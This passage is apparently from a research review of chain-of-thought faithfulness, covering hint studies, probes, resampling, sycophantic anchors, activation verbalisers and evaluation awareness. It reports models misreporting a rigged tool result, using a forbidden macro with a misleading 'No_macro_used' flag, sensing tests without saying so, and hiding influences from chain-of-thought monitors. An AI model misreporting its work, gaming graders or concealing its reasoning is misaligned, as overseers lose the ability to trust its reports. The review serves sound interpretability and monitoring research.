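A second test covered only responses that ended on the hinted option. The task was to separate motivated responses from aligned ones, where the hint merely matched the answer the model gave without it. Probes applied before the trace did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full trace and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the trace did much better for Qwen and Gemma, and better by a smaller margin for Llama.

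These probes may be detecting something other than commitment. A probe could separate motivated from aligned responses by detecting whether the hinted option is the one the model already favours. Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that make a similar comparison, checking whether a stated colour matches a banana. Predicting a switch among all responses is harder, but a probe could partly do this by detecting uncertainty, since almost any hint is more likely to change the answer when the model is unsure. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not intervene on the activations, and they leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the switch.

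Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to predict, at successive points in the trace, which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 midway, and returned to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

The high value at the start is unsurprising, because the model has just read the hint. The late rise may partly come from the answer the model is about to write, an objection Han and colleagues raised to answer probes, although the hint was also easy to recover when the model had rejected it. The dip does not rule out that the model had adopted Neptune as its conclusion and was arguing towards it, even though Neptune might then be expected to stay readable throughout. These probes read one token at a time, and on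 DeepSeek-R1 a one-token probe failed when a probe that combined tokens succeeded. The model also doesn't need to represent the hint at every token, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt whenever it is useful.

Two choices in the design may make early commitment look more likely than it is. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt produced one response. A hint that raised the chance of Neptune from 45% to 55% could therefore look the same as one that raised it from 0% to 100%. Generation also stopped at 2,048 tokens, which excludes the long traces in which small biases could accumulate most. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model reached a limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing its response on 41% of the mathematics problems.

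### Moving a hinted trace to a prompt without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied the text of the trace instead of the activations. They gave MMLU questions to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one, such as a professor's endorsement of a wrong option. On 40 questions, the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, they hand-picked one trace that ended on the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

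They then took the first sentence of each trace, put it in a prompt that had the question but no hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. At each step, the share of continuations that reached the hinted answer shows how strongly the text so far favours it.

This is a form of causal mediation analysis. Once the hint is removed from the prompt, it can affect the answer only through the transplanted sentences. Zaman and Srivastava measured this indirect effect for whole traces. Cutting the trace after every sentence also shows where the effect builds up.

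An invented example shows what the curves could look like. Without a hint, the model answers Neptune 10% of the time, and the hinted trace has six sentences.

| Sentences transplanted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small nudges | 10% | 15% | 22% | 31% | 42% | 54% | 65% |
| One decisive sentence | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| No influence through the text | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

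If the hint acts through many small nudges, each sentence multiplies the odds of Neptune by 1.6, and none raises its probability by more than 12 percentage points. If it acts through one decisive sentence, the third sentence accounts for the whole increase. That sentence might be the false claim that Jupiter takes 20 hours to rotate, and a reader who noticed the error would have found the hint's whole effect. If the curve stays flat, the written reasoning doesn't favour Neptune at all, so the model must have taken its answer directly from the hint.

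The real curves usually rose gradually, with no spike at any one sentence. The unhinted model also didn't immediately backtrack when given the biased text, as it might have if the reasoning had been plainly illogical. Across all the traces Macar and colleagues collected, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint, which suggests that hinted models reconsider less. They call this "nudged reasoning" and describe it as genuine but biased. They add that hints don't change the answer more than 80% of the time, which fits a mild influence better than one that overrides the model's reasoning.

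Sentence-by-sentence resampling can find sudden changes. The method comes from *Thought Anchors* (2025), which reports sharp spikes and dips in accuracy at sentences where the reasoning changes course.

The gradual rise is weaker evidence for nudging than it seems, because of how the researchers chose the traces. Suppose the model answers Neptune in 10 of 100 runs with no hint at all. Someone who took those ten traces, cut them up and resampled them would also see a curve that starts at 10% and climbs, since every one of the ten concludes in favour of Neptune. Only the average over all 100 traces would stay flat. Zhou and colleagues prove the general result for the probability Φ_t, judged after *t* steps, that the final answer will be correct:

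expected value of Φ_(t+1), given the trace so far = Φ_t

As long as the model continues in the same way, the probability of a hinted answer, like any accurate forecast, does not change on average as the trace proceeds. This no longer holds when traces are selected by their ending, so the 40 curves would have risen even if the hint had never influenced a word.

A fairer comparison would use every hinted trace, whatever its answer. If the hinted model answers Neptune 40% of the time, the average curve should climb from 10% towards 40%, and the hint would have caused that climb. Comparing the 40 traces with unhinted traces that reached the same wrong answers would also show whether the hint changes the shape of the curve or only how often such traces occur.

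Even with better sampling, the curve would show only how the text affects a model that has not seen the hint. It contains no information about the state of the model that wrote the text. A model that had committed to Neptune from the start could also write a case for it that persuades the other model sentence by sentence. The drop in "Wait" is similarly ambiguous, since Boppana and colleagues found that changes of course were about half as common in traces where the model was confident from the start.

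### What a name changes in a hiring decision

Besides the artificial influence of a professor's recommendation, Macar and colleagues studied one that matters outside the laboratory, the name on a résumé. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. The résumé stayed the same, while the name suggested a Black or a White person and a man or a woman. Models almost never cite race or gender as a reason in this kind of test, so any effect of the name is an unmentioned influence.

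Resampling is informative only when the answer can go either way, so the experiment used eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied. On average, the model said "yes" 46.3% of the time. It generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, and each trace was resampled once from every sentence. A single resample gives little information about one trace, so the analysis sorted each résumé's sentences into 32 clusters of similar meaning and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" after a sentence from each cluster.

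Most sentences changed the rate by a few percentage points at most. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate on all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 points, presumably because it made clear that an interview is a lower bar than a job. On one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

The name affected which of these sentences appeared. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for Black women than for White men, which matches the direction of the bias in the decisions. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.25 between a cluster's effect and the difference in how often it appeared. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap between these two groups, and the mediation was statistically significant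 for five of the eight résumés.

This best illustrates what nudging would look like. A trace that says a candidate is too senior, or that her skills are relevant, may be reasonable. The bias is in how often the model raises each point for different people, which no one can see from a single trace.

The 77.5% figure comes from a regression without resampling, so it can't show whether a sentence changes the decision or only reflects it. For example, Macar and colleagues report that traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a refusal 99% of the time, but writing the sentence has almost no effect because the earlier text has already determined the outcome. The regression could give the same result if reading the name inclined the model towards refusal and the model then wrote considerations to match.

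Some of the smaller effects may also be noise. Suggesting that a candidate was overqualified slightly raised the rate of "yes" on four résumés, although the paper lists overqualification among the common reasons for a "no". Even a sentence that only named the candidate moved the rate by as much as 2.6 points.

### Sentences where agreement with the user sets in

*Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) found much more abrupt changes. In these tests, a user chats with a reasoning model for several turns, often sharing something personal, then asks a science question and suggests a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model had answered correctly more than half the time without this pressure.

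He generated 20 continuations from each point between sentences. A sentence is a *sycophantic anchor* if continuations from just after it are correct at least 50 percentage points less often than continuations from just before it. In one example, a user whose grandmother's village a tsunami destroyed asks what happens at tectonic plate boundaries and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model at first favours the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it mentions the village and writes that it is leaning towards the user's suggestion. The logarithm of the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the suggested answer's probability falls from +5.4 to −2.4.

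In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 87% of the 101 traces that agreed with the user contained a strong anchor, compared with 13% of the 408 that stayed correct. Sycophantic anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace. The model seems to commit early, but during the opening sentences rather than before them.

Duszenko's count of 1,462 sycophantic anchors is puzzling, though, because it averages more than ten per trace among the traces that had any. The chance of a correct answer can't fall by 50 points ten times in one trace unless it rises again in between. Either these traces switch repeatedly between answers, or some of the labelled sentences don't meet the stated definition. In both cases, it would be wrong to conclude that one sentence determines the answer in a typical trace.

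The user's influence was also explicit in many of these traces. The word "user" appeared ten times as often in sycophantic anchors as in the sentences that committed the model to a correct answer, and in 22% of the sycophantic anchors the model treated the user's suggestion as something the answer had to satisfy. Macar and colleagues kept only traces that never mentioned the hint. This difference may explain why the two studies reached different results. A model that openly defers to the user can change its answer in a single sentence, but a silent trace has no such sentence, so the hint's influence is plausibly more spread out.

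Duszenko also trained probes to tell sycophantic anchors from other sentences. Across four models, the probes' balanced accuracy (50% is chance) rose from 55–68% at the last token of the prompt to 73–78% at the end of the anchor. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. The increase supports this, but accuracy was already above 63% in three of the models before they had written anything, so the prompt seems to contribute something.

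Part of the increase may reflect the words of the anchor. In a comparison that used a lower threshold for anchors, a classifier given only the text scored 75.9% on Falcon-H1R-7B, the only model trained by reinforcement learning, while the probe scored 67.2%. The two scored level on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the probe did much better only on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where it scored 91.9% and the text classifier scored 76.7%. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines a transformer with another architecture, may store the relevant information where he did not probe.

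### Do early commitment and nudging conflict?

On some hinted questions, the prompt sets only the odds of the hinted answer, and the text that the model happens to sample decides the outcome. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each hinted question, some responses to the same question could switch to the hinted answer while others did not. The activations before the first word depend only on the prompt, so they are the same in every run. If they fixed the answer, every run would end the same way. Early commitment therefore cannot mean that the answer to these questions is fixed before the first word. Mirtaheri and Belkin could not have seen this variation with one response per prompt.

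Nudging fits well with a weaker form of early commitment, in which the hint gives the model a tendency rather than a decision. Suppose the model leans slightly towards Neptune before it writes. It may then recall Neptune's period first and be less likely to check a doubtful figure for Jupiter. Each sentence becomes input for the next, so a small lean can grow. A probe would then predict the outcome in advance with moderate accuracy, and a transplanted trace would gradually raise the rate of the hinted answer, as the two studies found.

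A model's prior beliefs seem to act in a similar way to a hint. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found that when Mistral-7B had a stronger initial belief about a commonsense question, its reasoning tended to be shorter, with more support for one option and less argument against the others. Belief strength was also related to how the model used its reasoning to choose an answer. These are correlations in a model that was not trained for long reasoning, but they show how one early tendency could affect both the reasoning a model writes and how it then uses that reasoning.

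Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tracked such tendencies through the chain of thought in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used the Tuned Lens, which translates the activations at any layer into a prediction of the model's output. At each tenth of the chain of thought, they compared the model's preference for the answer it gave without a hint with its preference for the answer that a user or a professor had suggested.

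The lean towards the suggestion was already visible at the first output token. In responses that followed the suggestion both with and without a chain of thought, the lean grew stronger. In others it reversed, and the model returned to its own answer. In a third group, the model started with its own answer and drifted towards the suggested one. Feng and colleagues sorted the responses by outcome before plotting them, so some of the divergence between groups was guaranteed, but the reversals still show that an early lean can be overcome.

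They also found that, on questions with a correct answer, the most common flaw in chains of thought ending on the suggested option was inconsistency. The text supported another answer, or none, and then the conclusion abruptly switched to the suggestion. This pattern fits neither a gradual build-up nor a carefully prepared justification. A transplanted trace of this kind would stay near the baseline until its final sentences. The model would be taking the answer from the prompt despite what it had written.

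Which route has the larger effect also depends on the model and the hint, so a single account is unlikely to cover every case. With the same professor's recommendation as the hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that the direct effect was larger than the effect through the text for Gemma-3-4B on two datasets, and smaller for Llama-3-8B, also on two datasets. When the hint was a visual mark next to one option, the effect through the text was generally larger.

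Zaman and Srivastava also found signs of where nudges might occur. They examined chains of thought that contained no hint-related words, translating the output of the attention layers into words with a simpler relative of the Tuned Lens. Terms such as "professor" still appeared among the top five predictions in some places, including near the word "answer", at turning points such as "however", and at the beginnings of numbered steps. The text could continue in different ways in these places, so a bias could influence what comes next. But the researchers did not remove these signals to see whether the text changed.

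How much a hint can affect a long trace probably depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false sentence at 90 points in mathematics traces where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer. The sentence said that the model had made an error and that the answer was a specific wrong number. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. The false sentence had little lasting effect because a model can recalculate a sum. Mirtaheri and Belkin likewise found that models resisted hints most often on algebra problems and followed them more readily on commonsense questions, where the reasoning is less tightly constrained.

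Researchers could separate early commitment from nudging by extending the transplant experiment. After each cut, they would continue the trace both without the hint and with it still in the prompt. If the model had committed to Neptune by the third sentence, nearly all the hinted continuations from that point on would reach Neptune, while the share of unhinted continuations reaching it would still be rising with each later cut. If the hint was only nudging the model, both shares would rise together, with the hinted share somewhat higher. This would double the compute for a procedure that already needs a lot of it, but it requires no access to activations. The experiment should include hinted traces that ended on other answers, to avoid the selection problem.

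A more decisive experiment would control when the model can use the hint. Researchers would put the hint after the question, so that the activations on the question's words could not contain information about it. In one condition, the model would read the hint normally, but researchers would block attention to it from the start of the trace. In the other, they would replace the activations at every position between the hint and the trace with those from an unhinted run, but let the model attend to the hint throughout.

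If the model commits to the hinted answer early, blocking its later access to the hint should change little, and replacing the early activations should remove most of the effect. If the hint instead nudges the model each time the model refers back to it, the results should be the opposite. If the effect survived the blocking, cutting and transplanting those traces would show whether the early state worked through the sentences or bypassed them. The experiment would also need a control that blocks attention to an irrelevant sentence of the same length, since interfering with attention can disrupt an answer by itself.

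## Why does the written reasoning leave the influence out?

Most of the studies described so far explain how a hint changes the answer, but not why the trace fails to mention the hint. An expert's recommendation might lead a model to answer Neptune through an early commitment or through many small nudges, but in either case the model could still write that the expert had swayed it.

There are at least four possible explanations. First, the cue may change the answer without the model representing it as a reason, so the model has nothing to report. Second, the model may represent the cue's influence but write in the style of the explanations it learned from, which don't usually mention such influences. For example, a textbook answer about the length of a planet's day discusses rotation and doesn't mention who recommended which option. Third, the prompt may give the model a role, such as a salesperson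 or an impartial examiner, and the model may write what someone in that role would write. Fourth, training may have taught the model to leave such influences out.

More than one of these may be true of the same trace, but they predict different results.

| Explanation | What the activations should contain | What should make a mention more likely |
|---|---|---|
| No represented reason | Effects of the cue, but nothing that marks it as a reason for the answer | Very little, unless something informs the model of the effect |
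| Habits of prose | The cue's influence, even while the model writes about other things | Giving the cue a job in the reasoning |
| Role | A representation of the role that shapes the text | A different role with the same cue |
| Learned silence | Some change from training that makes mentions less likely | Reversing that change |

### Causes that the model doesn't represent as reasons

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a model that seems to have had no access to the cause of its own answer. While working on a problem about the area of a triangle during training, Opus 4.6 kept correctly calculating 24 and then writing 48. In the published extract of its reasoning, the model repeatedly remarks on the conflict, saying "I keep writing 48 by accident" and suggesting that a demon has possessed it. The extract never mentions the likely cause, which is that the training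 data listed 48 as the answer, so training had rewarded the model for writing it. An attribution graph traced the 48 to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem.

Writing habits can't explain this omission, because the model wrote about little else. The system card doesn't report suppressing the "say 48" feature, so the evidence for the cause is the graph and the known labelling error. The case also differs from a hint test because a memorised answer is stored in the model's parameters, whereas a hint is in the prompt, where the model can read it.

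Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes, applied at the end of the reasoning trace, recovered an unmentioned hint from Qwen's and Gemma's activations with more than 86% accuracy. This rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the activations contain no readable information about the hint by the time the model answers. But the probes detect which option the hint named, and a model can represent "the expert said D" without representing "I am choosing D because the expert said so".

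One way to look for the second kind of representation is to ask the model about it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) asked models that had followed a hint without mentioning it whether they had noticed it and whether it had influenced them. A late admission doesn't prove that the model noticed the hint and chose not to report it, although the paper treats it as proof. The hint is still in the conversation when the second question draws attention to it, so the model can reread it and infer that it probably had an effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, which suggests that such answers may reveal little about the original computation.

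### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what researchers trained it to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, without researchers having to decide in advance what to look for.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbaliser* receives the residual stream at one token and one layer, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *activation reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

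error = average of ‖**h** − AR(*z*)‖²

Here **h** is the original activation, *z* is the description, and AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt to recover **h** from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to closer reconstructions. If the reconstructor can rebuild most of a vector from a description, the description must carry much of the vector's information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure this with the fraction of variance explained:

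FVE = 1 − error / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. A fresh copy of the model produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so the researchers first trained both networks on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text snippet. Reinforcement learning then improved the reconstructions. To check that the networks hadn't developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary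 meaning of the words.

Researchers can also use the descriptions to steer the model. When Opus 4.6 wrote the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break referred to a rabbit. The researchers rewrote it to refer to a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. At a high enough steering strength, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the second line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The intervention worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were garbled.

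### What Opus 4.6 did not write

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a code tool rigged to return 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and that it attended more to this earlier result than to the tool's output. The NLA descriptions supported this account because they mentioned deception at the misreported number but not at the tokens leading up to it. Features related to deception also became active after the model had written the number. Anthropic concludes that the model didn't misreport the result in order to deceive, but registered afterwards that its report was misleading.

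The first explanation therefore covers only part of this omission. While the model was producing 491, it showed no sign of representing a reason to leave out 492. After it wrote the number, its activations did represent that something was wrong, but it didn't correct the report. The system card describes no intervention on this case, such as suppressing the earlier result to see whether the model would then report 492. The evidence, a graph and several descriptions that agree, is weaker than the suppression tests that supported the cosine example.

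Anthropic also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without writing that it had. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one transcript of this scenario, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

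To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of any of them referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, no response mentioned a test in writing. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

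Nobody can compare these results with what the model "really" believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards representations of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations they tried.

The system card reports a similar steering test on the blackmail scenario. The researchers built a vector from the difference between a prompt saying the model was being tested and one saying it was having a conversation, then subtracted that vector while the model ran. Written mentions of a test nearly disappeared. Unwritten awareness also fell but remained fairly common. Perhaps a representation has to be quite strong before the model writes about it. But the measure of unwritten awareness is also more sensitive,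 since one description in 50 is enough to count.

This tests the awareness measures causally, but it doesn't show that awareness changed what the model did. In Anthropic's automated audits, subtracting the same vector made misaligned behaviour moderately more common, while random vectors had much smaller effects. But in the blackmail scenario, misbehaviour stayed near zero in every condition, so there is no evidence that an unwritten suspicion caused the model's refusal to blackmail the engineer. A trace isn't unfaithful just because it leaves out something that didn't affect the answer.

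A toy task provides better evidence of an unwritten influence. A user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token in the prompt and turned the edit into a steering vector. This vector increased the share of odd replies more than a random vector did.

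The belief about the reward therefore seems to have influenced the choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface. The model's reply in the published example was also just "42", so it had little opportunity to explain its choice. The experiment is better evidence that the model represented the influence than that a chain of thought left it out.

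Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open-weight models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign that the model had recognised it was being tested.

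The probe's score on a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested. The strongest rank correlation in any model was below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did better. A low correlation was likely, though, because almost every response had a mention score of zero. Steering towards the "evaluator" side of the direction raised the average mention score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But adding a topic to a model's activations often makes the model write about it, so the result doesn't show what normally keeps the topic out.

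### How a description can be wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, for example, the verbaliser may name a historical source the passage never mentions. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, statements on general topics were accurate about 64% of the time, but specific quotations or numbers only 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, since repeated statements are more likely to be true.

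These accuracy figures apply only to statements about the input text, which anyone can check. The statements that matter for unfaithful reasoning are about the model's suspicions or intentions, which cannot be checked in the same way.

The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. In another of Anthropic's examples, from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and included a variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The NLA descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model's written output didn't discuss a grader. A person who saw the code would probably suspect the same thing. The verbaliser doesn't see the code, but the activations on that line presumably contain a lot of information about it, from which the verbaliser might infer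 a motive that the model never represented. Its early training on imagined accounts of what a model is thinking could encourage this.

Recognising a kind of text is also different from believing that one is being tested. One description counted as evidence of awareness was "consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a coding benchmark. A model could learn to recognise the format of benchmark questions, as it does that of a recipe, without concluding that it is being tested. The steering and realism experiments give some evidence that the measure tracks something relevant, but they can't establish what a particular description means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in one.

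### Influences that the reasoning has no use for

A model may represent an influence internally but leave it out of the written reasoning because mentioning it would serve no purpose. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the statements in a chain of thought generally have a function, and that mentioning a hint often has none. For example, if a model is comparing the rotation speeds of Jupiter and Neptune, writing down that Jupiter turns once every ten hours helps with the comparison, but writing down that an expert favours Neptune doesn't help with any later step.

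The chains of thought that hints produce look like ordinary explanations. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the model reinterprets an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay unobstructed. In another, it skips glaciers and grasslands on the way to the hinted answer. The bias affects how the model interprets a term or which options it considers.

If usefulness determines what a model mentions, making an influence useful to the reasoning should lead the model to mention it. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested something close to this on seven reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*. They put the same irrelevant detail into a prompt in two ways. In one version, the user mentioned the detail in passing. For example, a user choosing a flight might remark that people have criticised an airline's labour practices.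 In the other, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. They repeated the comparison with ratings, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks.

Another model, given the detail to look for, then read the traces of responses that had changed. It detected the influence in 60% to 94% of cases when the user had told the original model to act on the detail and hide it. When the detail was only an aside, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four tasks, 11 points lower in a third, and about the same in the fourth. The traces revealed more when the instructions were to conceal the influence, presumably because the models had to work out how to follow them.

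Duzan and Cooper Stickland also split some details into chains of facts and scattered them through the prompt. For example, one company operates the airline and hires a second for ground handling, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. They made the chains so long that a model couldn't connect an option to its fact without written reasoning. When the task was to choose between two options, detection rose from 12% to 51%.

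The rise supports the idea that models write down what they need to work out, and it fits Dhoot and colleagues' finding that models rarely followed hard-to-decode hints without mentioning them. But the monitor still missed about half of the changed choices. Unfavourable words near a company's name may have swayed some models even though they didn't connect the facts. In that case the detail may never have functioned as a reason, and the first explanation would apply.

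### Writing in the role that the prompt sets

Petrova and Burden argue in *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision* that a chain of thought can express a role while something else mostly determines the answer. They studied models that recommend harmful products when the system prompt tells them to maximise profit. In the chain of thought, the model weighs safety against profit as though the choice were open, then recommends the product that the prompt favours.

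In Gemma-3-12B, the researchers traced the answer to a direction in the residual stream at layer 19 of 48, which they call a persona axis. They constructed the direction in three independent ways and got much the same result. The persona alone produced most of the answer. Using the logit lens, a simpler relative of the Tuned Lens, they also found that the preference created by the prompt roughly doubled at the position where the model gives its answer.

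They then compared the effect of replacing the content of the chain of thought with the effect of replacing the system prompt. New reasoning moved the outcome about two-thirds as much as a new prompt. For example, if a new prompt lowered the rate of harmful recommendations by 60 percentage points, new reasoning would lower it by about 40. The findings held in four more models with 12 to 14 billion parameters: Mistral-Nemo, Qwen3-14B, Phi-4 and OLMo-2-13B. The extent of a model's safety training determined whether the prompt influenced it enough to change the answer.

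Petrova and Burden conclude that the model isn't lying, because the text expresses values that came from the prompt. They also conclude that the chain of thought doesn't redirect the decision, which is hard to reconcile with its effect being two-thirds as large as the system prompt's. They report that the direction associated with the chain of thought's content is closely aligned with the persona axis, so swapping the reasoning may also change part of the persona. In that case the role would affect the decision partly through the text, much as a hint does when it changes the reasoning.

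The study has other limits as an explanation of why the written reasoning omits an influence. Petrova and Burden have published an abstract and a summary but no full paper, and neither compares steering along the persona axis with steering along random directions. The five models are not known for long reasoning traces, although Qwen3-14B has an optional thinking mode. The chain of thought does mention profit, but it misrepresents how much the prompt had already biased the choice.

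A role can even make an influence more explicit. In an example from *The Missing Red Line* (2026), the prompt makes a model a "profit optimization agent" for a company that sells cleaning products. In its reasoning, the model calls one product "a dangerous, potentially lethal cocktail" and says it is committed to maximising profit. It recommends the product, with instructions telling the customer not to dilute it. The reasoning leaves out nothing about why the model made the recommendation, so a role doesn't by itself explain an omission.

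A role may also influence a model by some means other than the goal it states. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to maximise quarterly returns and varied whether concealment would preserve or forfeit an investment's gains. With a positively worded scenario, the instruction raised Gemma's rate of concealment by 12 percentage points when concealment preserved the gains and by 3 points when it forfeited them. The increases for Qwen were 9 and 4 points. If the models had been pursuing returns, the instruction should have lowered the rate when concealment forfeited the gains. However, the comparison was exploratory, and checks on how the models represented the payoffs fell below the study's standard, so the models may not have understood what concealment would cost.

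The best evidence for the role explanation in reasoning models comes from another part of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's study. They added the kind of system prompt that a developer might use to reduce bias, such as an instruction to focus on price, timing and convenience. The prompt changed the reasons the models wrote, but the irrelevant asides still changed their choices. Detection in the two-option task fell from 16% to 5%. However, three of the seven models were Claude models, for which the monitor saw only summaries of the traces.

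### Directions that raise the rate of mention

If the model has the information and something keeps it out of the text, researchers might be able to change how often the model mentions a hint without changing how often it follows it. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried this with three instruction-tuned models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They took the average activations from chains of thought that mentioned a hint, subtracted the average activations from those that didn't, and added the resulting vector at every token the model wrote.

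The table shows the results before and after steering. "Unmentioned use" is the share of hinted answers whose chain of thought doesn't mention the hint.

| Model and questions | Chose the hinted answer | Mentioned the hint | Unmentioned use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor's opinion | 32% → 35% | 62% → 89% | 31% → 5% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, four kinds of hint | 71% → 70% | 47% → 54% | 48% → 42% |
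| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA, four kinds of hint | 41% → 41% | 47% → 48% | 46% → 41% |
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, four kinds of hint | 63% → 64% | 52% → 51% | 39% → 40% |

In the first row, steering nearly eliminated unmentioned use of the professor's opinion on MMLU, while the model chose the hinted answer about as often as before. The model's internal tendency to mention a hint can therefore change separately from its tendency to follow one. For Gemma-3 12B, a vector built from one kind of hint worked about as well on the others, so it seems to represent something broader than "mention the professor".

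The effect was small or absent elsewhere. On GPQA, with a professor's opinion as the hint, steering Gemma-3 12B added a mention of the hint to 22% of the chains of thought and removed one from 16%. This suggests that much of the steering's effect was to disrupt the reasoning without pushing it toward mentioning the hint. It isn't clear why the method worked so much better on MMLU, partly because the researchers chose a different layer for each combination of question set and hint.

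The successful result is also less informative than it first appears about why the model leaves hints out. One of the vectors worked by making the model more likely to write that it should consider the hints in the problem, and it had nearly the same effect as the others. Steering may simply act like an added instruction to discuss hints, which the model can follow by looking back at the prompt. A mention produced this way needn't reflect a reason the model had represented and was withholding. It may even be inaccurate, since the hint may have played no part in the answer.

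*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026) earlier reported larger effects in thinking models. Nguyen and colleagues cite an improvement of up to 46% from that paper, with side effects below 5%. The 46% figure covers only traces that were unfaithful before steering, so it isn't directly comparable with the changes in the table. Neither study identifies a feature that normally suppresses mentions of a hint, which would be the most direct evidence of learned silence.

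### Learned silence and deliberate concealment

Training can make a model leave an influence out of its written reasoning. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model that uses hints without ever mentioning them. But ordinary training doesn't always have this effect. Heidari and colleagues compared successive versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model and found that the share of responses showing any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final reasoning model.

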